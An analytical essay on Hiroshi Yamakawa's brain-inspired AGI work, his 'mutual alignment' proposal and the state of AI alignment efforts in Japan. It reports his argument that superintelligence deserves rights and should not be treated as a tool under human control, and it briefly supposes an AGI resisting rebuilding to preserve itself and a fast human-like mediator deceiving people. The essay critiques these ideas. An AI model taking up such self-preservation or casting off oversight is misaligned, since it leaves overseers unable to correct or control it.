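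In 2021, Yamakawa expected BRA-based systems to reproduce human abilities almost exactly, and he called their "familiarity with humans" in communication their greatest use. That is plausible for conversation, but a shared brain structure need not bring shared values. Two people with nearly identical brain layouts can want opposite things, and many tyrants presumably had ordinary brains. Much of what a person values comes from experience, which a wiring diagram does not specify. The Transmitter also warns that "we must not naively think that everything about humans is inherently safe".

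The rodent data may matter here too, because many of the regions beneath the neocortex are closely involved in emotion and motivation. These regions are fairly similar across mammals, so the substitution may do little harm, but human-like feelings are not guaranteed. Yamakawa partly addresses bad behaviour by suggesting that knowledge of human cognitive impairments could help engineers deal with problems in brain-like AI. This would help with malfunctions, but not with a healthy mind that has selfish goals.

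Familiarity is also a weaker argument for brain-inspired AGI than it was in 2021, since language models without a brain-like layout now talk easily with people.

### Mediation and mutual alignment

Yamakawa argued for a mediator in a one-page 2024 paper on human-brain-type AI, written for a symposium marking the 30th anniversary of Niigata University of International and Information Studies. The university is far from Tokyo, and the paper does not record anything he said at the Tokyo conferences.

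He began with the moral standing of superintelligence. A superintelligence might try to preserve itself, pursue goals and react to its circumstances with something like pain or discomfort. If so, he argued, people who oppose discrimination should, to be consistent, recognise it as a new kind of being with sovereignty and dignity. In his view, present alignment research is limited by its assumption that superintelligence is just a tool for people to control. He thought it more realistic to reduce existential risk by recognising superintelligence's rights and building a good relationship with it on equal terms.

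From this he arrived at "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence both adjust to each other, each respecting the other's standing. In ordinary alignment, only the AI has to change. A human-brain-type AGI could help because it would think like a person but at close to the speed of a superintelligence, and because people could interpret its thinking through the brain. Yamakawa gave five examples of what it might do:

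- **Explainer:** serve as a simulator from which a superintelligence unlike the brain can learn how people think and act.
- **Evangelist:** explain to people how such a superintelligence reasons, and what superintelligences have concluded in discussion with each other.
- **Preserver:** carry on human culture, with values close to people's and perhaps a virtual body.
- **Successor:** develop into a brain-like superintelligence that people accept as their descendant and support.
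- **Advocate:** argue among superintelligences that the people still living should survive, and promote their welfare.

Only the explainer, evangelist and advocate are go-betweens. The preserver and successor would preserve something of humanity whether or not any humans were left, much like the "digital sapiences" of Yamakawa's 2023 scenario. A plan could therefore succeed in those two roles without helping anyone alive at the time.

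The argument about rights gives a moral reason and a practical one. The moral reason depends on whether a superintelligence has experiences that matter, and Yamakawa put the word "feel" in quotation marks. If it has them, people may owe it consideration even if they gain nothing in return. The practical reason is that respect might improve relations, though rights, like treaties, would do little with a superintelligence that doesn't care about people. Yamakawa also describes alignment research too broadly. Many alignment researchers want AI to share human values, which is a different aim from keeping a tool under control.

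A mediator also needs the trust of both sides, but what makes one side trust it may make the other suspicious. People might trust an AGI that thinks like them and takes their side, but a superintelligence would have reason to see it as a lobbyist, especially in the advocate's role. People also could not easily check an AGI that thinks far faster than they do, so if it told them that a superintelligence's plan was harmless, they would have to take its word for it. Human-like minds are also capable of ambition and deceit, so a very fast one could itself be dangerous.

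The explainer seems the least necessary of the three roles, because a superintelligence could learn a great deal about people from their writing and would probably understand them better than they understand it. The evangelist would meet a greater need, since people are likely to have trouble keeping up.

Yamakawa's 2025 Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis partly answers the question of trust, since a benevolent superintelligence would probably listen to a mediator. But it would also need a mediator less, because it would already want people to do well and could explain itself to them.

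### If superintelligence arrives by another route

WBAI is still far from having an AGI. In 2021 Yamakawa set four milestones: a wiring diagram of nearly the whole brain, a matching set of functions, integrated software that covers both, and a search for AGI by running and testing that software in a virtual world. By April 2024 WBAI had a whole-brain anatomical dataset, although designers still had to add missing circuits and mark some of them as "makeshift". The functions are being completed region by region.

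Researchers present much of this work at WBAI's international workshops. The first took place online on 16 July 2024, with four talks and a tutorial on preparing BRA data. Yamakawa (2025), in *The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, announced the next for 24 February 2025 in Tokyo's Nihonbashi district, with the public joining online. There, Taniguchi and colleagues presented data joining the hippocampal formation to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. At the third workshop, in Okinawa on 24 November 2025, Taniguchi said that using this data to build software for a robot whose navigation responds to emotion was still future work. The remaining problems he listed included modernising the individual modules, getting them to communicate in real time and scaling up.

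In April 2026 WBAI was inviting nominations for its annual award, worth 50,000 yen, and planning its eleventh symposium for that summer or autumn. In *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, Yamakawa (2026) named the previous year's winners, one of whom had helped to build a "virtual brain twin" from patients' brain wiring. Neighbouring fields are not close to a complete human-like system either. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026), a research roadmap, describes a single whole-brain model that can handle many different tasks as a "highly aspirational" long-term goal. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), researchers can simulate a whole insect-scale nervous system on one device.

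The most capable AI systems are large neural networks whose designs draw little on the layout of the brain. Yamakawa allowed for this in the Niigata paper. He wrote that people should be ready to convert the earliest versions of AGI into a human-brain type, whichever project builds the first one. WBAI would therefore publish its design information as soon as possible.

He did not explain how the conversion would work. In November 2025 Taniguchi was still asking how to map language models onto the brain, whether they correspond only to its language areas, and whether researchers could make them more like a human brain. Conversion depends on the answers. The AGI's owners would also have to agree to rebuild a valuable working system, and the AGI might resist in order to preserve itself. Rebuilding its mind to make it more human would also be hard to reconcile with respecting its dignity. Yamakawa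 could reply that the first AGI need not have the standing of a superintelligence, but he did not say when an AI would gain that standing.

A better option might be to leave the first AGI as it is and use it to build a separate human-brain-type AGI. Much BRA work consists of reading papers, recording connections and checking that they are consistent. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024), in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, were already working towards automating brain-inspired software design. An AGI could speed this up greatly, though it could only use measurements that people had already made. The bigger worry is that an AI people did not yet trust would be building the mediator meant to help them trust it. If WBAI had published a specification beforehand, people would at least have something to check the result against, which is a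 good reason to finish one early. Even then, the mediator would probably come too late for the first months or years after AGI, when Yamakawa expected AI's ethics to be least mature.

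## Japan's place in alignment research and the links the meetings made

The first AGI will probably come from outside Japan, so Yamakawa's plans depend on developers in other countries noticing them. He also needs colleagues in Japan, and he has tried to explain why so few people there discuss existential risk from AI.

### Why Japan is quiet about existential risk

On 11 March 2023, the first day of JAC 2023, Shoka Kadoi put a question to readers of LessWrong in Japanese and English: *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* Yamakawa later posted an answer. Its exact date is unknown, but an early copy of the discussion does not include it, which suggests that he wrote it after May 2024. Yamakawa gave eight reasons why Japan tends to be passive on the subject, four of them cultural, two cognitive and two international:

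- **Expecting cooperation:** a polytheistic outlook and AI-friendly anime encourage people to see AI as a partner, so they underestimate the danger.
- ***Sontaku*:** people guess what their superiors want and act on it unasked, which discourages them from raising unwelcome risks.
- **Preferring concrete cases:** people like to discuss particular situations, such as what a regulation should contain, and find abstract strategy difficult.
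- **Agile governance:** a policy of adjusting flexibly as technology changes often delays action on long-term risks.
- **Unawareness:** few people understand how fast AI is improving or that AGI is feasible.
- **Scale:** the risk is so large that people find it hard to treat as real.
- **Language:** most of the discussion is in English.
- **Low expectations:** Japan has little presence in AI technology or risk strategy, so other countries expect little from it.

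He gave each reason in a sentence or so, without evidence. Some do little to explain how Japan differs from other countries. People everywhere struggle to take a risk of extinction seriously, and employees in most countries avoid telling managers things they do not want to hear. *Sontaku* helps explain the difference only if it is stronger in Japan than elsewhere. That may well be true, but he did not try to show it.

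Japan has been active on AI in general. Takahashi's slides of June 2024 list academic meetings on AI and society from 2015, draft government guidelines in 2017, national principles in 2019 and the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework that Japan launched with the other G7 countries in 2023. He found attention to long-term risks lacking, because the main focus had been on problems such as bias, copyright and fake news. Officials who could negotiate an international framework for AI presumably knew enough English to follow a debate about extinction, though many researchers may not have.

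The idea that people in Japan expect AI to cooperate has better support. In *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the organisers of JAC 2023 wrote that they found Japan more optimistic about technology than the West. They thought that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto led people there to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and aligned by default. A senior RIKEN researcher, whom the organisers did not name, told the conference that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible but that living alongside one seemed possible. The remark resembles Yamakawa's position, but RIKEN is a very large institute and he is only a visitor there, so the resemblance is not enough to attribute it to him.

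The organisers were generalising from a small group. Araya chose the Japanese guests, who, given Kanai's work on consciousness, were probably more interested in machine minds than most Japanese AI researchers are.

Yamakawa hopes for partnership with AI but also argues at length that people will lose control, so the hope need not make people complacent. The risk is that others will adopt only the hope, because it is appealing. Kadoi wrote of sharing the expectation, found in some science fiction animation, that people can get on well with AI and robots. The organisers of the July 2025 event on Yamakawa's manifesto introduced the speaker Hitoshi Matsubara in their announcement, AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, as an AI researcher who had wanted since childhood to make the cartoon robot Astro Boy real.

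Participants at JAC 2023 also discussed at length how poorly the word "alignment" translates into Japanese. This made it harder for them to grasp what a "misaligned" AI would be, and some feared it would slow the growth of an alignment community. Better translation software will not solve this. In *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, a member of AI Safety Tokyo doubted that a shortage of machine translations was holding the field back, since web browsers already provide them. Another member agreed and thought the field instead lacked an explanation of why British and American views on AI are relevant to Japan.

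Yamakawa treated the preference for concrete cases as an obstacle, but others in Kadoi's thread thought arguments for AI safety could make use of it. A New York lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years and was a founding member of AI Safety Tokyo suspected that abstract arguments would never catch on in Japan. He said they tend to end with a very small chance of a very specific disaster and a call for urgent prevention, while contextual arguments end with a high chance of social disruption and an urgent need to gather information, which more people will accept. An economic theorist in Tokyo, posting as ColinRowat, also preferred practical arguments and thought they should do well in a country famous for avoiding risk. He had just spent a weekend, apparently at JAC 2023, without speaking to anyone who had worked on safety-critical systems such as aircraft or nuclear power.

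This is good advice for getting people's attention, but the lawyer's two arguments may lead people to different concerns. Someone who expects AI to disrupt society might support retraining schemes and copyright rules without thinking about losing control of a superintelligence.

The lawyer Hiroki Habuka and Yamakawa also disagreed about agile governance. In CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, Habuka described it as one of three pillars of Japan's AI policy, with many parties sharing the work of governing instead of taking commands from above. Habuka thought this wiser than the European Union's legislation against specific problems. Akiko Murakami, executive director of the government's AI Safety Institute, took a similar view in a talk abstract for OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), a public forum in Yokohama. Murakami considered guidelines more suitable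 than hard regulation because AI changes so quickly. That is reasonable for most problems with AI, since a government that reacts late can still repair much of the damage. But Yamakawa's objection holds for the risks he has in mind, because people may have no chance to adjust the rules after losing control.

### Whether Japan matters enough

One reader asked Kadoi how important it was to promote alignment in Japan. This reader had not heard of much progress towards transformative AI there and wondered whether enough people were working on possible AGI to justify a special effort. Another pointed out that crossing each cultural gap takes a lot of work and that resources are limited. A third suggested that if Japanese academics were less "allergic" to alignment than Western ones, the United States could later import the ideas back.

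In slides from June 2025, Hayashi, Yamakawa's fellow director at ALIGN, wrote that Japan was not even in the race to AGI, which he located in San Francisco and between Beijing and Shanghai. He saw this as a reason to work on safety. He argued that most researchers cannot take part in building AGI and so will move into newer fields, and that they can contribute to alignment without knowing how the leading systems work inside. His example was OpenAI's safety testing, which drew on research into risks by outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Safety Institute.

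Hayashi also offered a simpler explanation for Japan's passivity than Yamakawa's. He suggested that only the companies and governments trying to build AGI think seriously about alignment. This explains Japan's case without a theory of national character, but it fits Canada less well. Takahashi included Canada among the countries where safety organisations were multiplying, although none of the leading AGI developers is Canadian. Having one very prominent local researcher, Yoshua Bengio, may have been enough to make the difference there.

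Takahashi argued that Japan's absence was a missed opportunity because Japan is the only Asian country in the G7, has many researchers, and would add geographical and cultural variety to the governance of AI. Japan's G7 membership is the best answer to the sceptics in Kadoi's thread, since a government can influence international rules even if its country has no leading AI company.

### What the two conferences produced

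JAC 2023 had 65 participants: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the event to a friend. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they had learned more about alignment, and most people reported a sense of urgency about it. Western participants tended to find the event less useful, and the organisers thought that those who already knew the field had probably not advanced their research ideas. The organisers did not publish the number of replies, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 91% figure is.

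By the time the organisers wrote their review, participants had set up a Slack channel, AI Alignment Japan, with nearly 150 members. Some had begun translating texts, and Conjecture was talking to two researchers about possible projects. Araya had hired at least one person to work on alignment full-time. The hire is the firmest of these results because it commits money to alignment work, which joining a Slack channel does not. The organisers could not yet tell whether the group would grow and produce research or only keep talking.

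TAIS 2024 had 105 in-person attendees, including the speakers. Its live streams had about 400 viewers, but never more than 18 at once. The organisers received 68 survey responses from in-person attendees and reported a 58% response rate, though 68 out of 105 is 65%. They knew that experienced researchers had got little from JAC 2023 and wanted to do better. Of the 15 speakers who replied, 13 thought TAIS had been worth their time.

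The organisers reported that 45% of in-person attendees had met a new research collaborator. If that is a share of the 68 respondents, about 31 people met one, or 30% of everyone present if none of the non-respondents did. That is a good result for two days, but some of these new collaborators may never write a paper together. The organisers also said it was too early to know whether useful research would follow.

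Only 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers. That would be about 21 people, compared with 27 participants from Japan at JAC 2023, so the larger conference may have reached fewer Japanese researchers. The organisers translated their website and press releases but found simultaneous interpretation too expensive. They suggested that Japanese speakers who would not have enjoyed a conference in English might have stayed away, or that migrants in Japan might be more interested in AI safety than Japanese nationals. The first explanation would support Yamakawa's point about language. Attendees with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as everyone else. This does not count against his point, because the survey did not include people who stayed away because of the language.

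Both surveys recorded how people felt soon after an event they had chosen to attend, with no comparison group of similar researchers who did not attend. The surveys also do not isolate Yamakawa's influence. Participants at JAC 2023 rated whole sections of the programme, so their score for the second morning covers his talk, the other talks and the open discussion. He is not known to have given a talk at TAIS 2024.

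A few contacts lasted or recurred. Kanai and Tallinn were scheduled to hold a public conversation at JAC 2023 and another at the Yokohama forum in June 2024. Hendrycks spoke at TAIS 2024, and by that June Takahashi was listing him as an external adviser to ALIGN. Hendrycks may have agreed to advise ALIGN before he came to Tokyo, so the connection may not have come from the conference.

### ALIGN

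According to the abstract of Takahashi's Yokohama talk, he and his colleagues founded ALIGN in 2023 because Japan was neglecting long-term AI risks. His slides give the date as September 2024, but he gave the talk in June 2024, so he may have meant September 2023. Kanai co-founded ALIGN in the same year he co-organised JAC 2023, so the conference may have encouraged him, though Takahashi did not mention it as a reason.

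ALIGN aims to build a community of researchers and practitioners who can help society adopt AI harmoniously. It does research, brings people together and explains alignment to the public. In June 2024, it had about 100 active volunteers on Slack and was about to launch what Takahashi called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. His goal for the next 18 months was to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan.

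The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) also invited researchers abroad to speak online. Its event pages list 22 attendees for *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment* and 61 for *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy*. Hayashi put the community at more than 290 members in June 2025, though this may include people who had never taken part. ALIGN had also established a presence at the Japanese AI society's annual conference, where Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi (2025) presented work in a session that Takatsuki, an ALIGN researcher, had helped to organise. This is reasonable progress for a group of volunteers, but it falls well short of making alignment a normal part of policy.

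Yamakawa's clearest contribution to ALIGN has been to its long-range research. Of the five pieces of work Takahashi showed as examples of ALIGN's projects, two were by Yamakawa. One was the Post-Singularity Symbiosis proposal. The other, which he was preparing with Hayashi, was a study of whether a society of people, AI and superintelligence could settle into a stable state. They planned to use a model of how groups come to share beliefs and track its variational free energy, which is lower when beliefs fit observations well. Takahashi and Kanai have represented ALIGN at the larger meetings.

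Kadoi returned to the LessWrong thread nearly a year and a half after asking the question and reported on a symposium held the day before to celebrate ALIGN's establishment. The timing fits the "flagship event" that Takahashi had planned for 9 September 2024. Representatives of ALIGN, the government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Governance Association, an industry body, said they wanted to work together. Kadoi named no speakers and mentioned Yamakawa only as a co-author of the Post-Singularity Symbiosis proposal, so there is no record that Yamakawa spoke.

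### Money or strategy

By 2026 the main subject of dispute had become money, which Yamakawa had not included among his eight reasons. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours studying the finances and grant applications of Japan's safety groups and independent researchers. He estimated that they were about $2.1 million short, and that in 2027 they could usefully hire some 35 researchers and 10 other staff. By his figures, employing a researcher costs about $60,000 a year in Japan, compared with $105,000 to $140,000 in the United States. At $60,000 each, 45 people would cost $2.7 million, so he must have assumed some other income or cheaper posts.

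Koskinen acknowledged that he had an interest in the outcome. His best evidence was that he knew about a dozen people who had come to Japan, done independent safety research for six months, failed to find funding and left the field. People close to him had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only tiny ones for venue fees had succeeded. The annual conference, which began in Tokyo, moved to Oxford in 2026, partly because there was too little money to keep it in Tokyo.

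The Japanese government is spending much more. Koskinen reported that the AI Safety Institute's funding rose from ¥380 million in one supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion, about $56 million, in the next year's. By April 2026 it had 31 staff, and the prime minister wanted it to grow to about 200. Very little of this money helps the non-profits, because the institute runs no grant programmes and the government's research money goes mainly to companies. AISI Japan (2024) described itself as "not an R&D organization" and said its remit included surveys, standards and methods for assessing safety. Koskinen noted that it had published guides and an open-source evaluation tool but no evaluations of the most advanced models.

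A research engineer at a Tokyo start-up, which was building an environment for such evaluations under contract to the institute, replied that money would change nothing until Japan had a strategy. The engineer thought a country should first choose a speciality that meets one of its own needs, then fund it. Singapore chose the testing and accreditation of AI systems, and the American organisation FAR.AI opened its first foreign office there in July 2026. South Korea's institute evaluates the models in a national competition every six months. The engineer admitted that FAR.AI might have chosen Singapore for reasons other than its strategy.

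The engineer's argument applies better to the government than to the volunteers. The institute's budget grew 23-fold in a year, but it published no evaluation of an advanced model. This suggests that money was not its main problem, although new staff and contracts take time to show results. A trained researcher who leaves because nobody will pay a salary needs funding, which a national strategy would not provide.

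The failed applications fit both explanations, since funders may have had too little money to spare for Japan or may have seen no plan that convinced them. They may also have expected little from Japan, which was the last reason on Yamakawa's list. Koskinen's own plan has a slight weakness here. If money ran short, he would cut two research grants first, because he preferred a range of approaches to one larger research bet. That makes sense for sustaining a community, but a funder who wants to know what Japan would contribute to alignment would probably ask about the research first.
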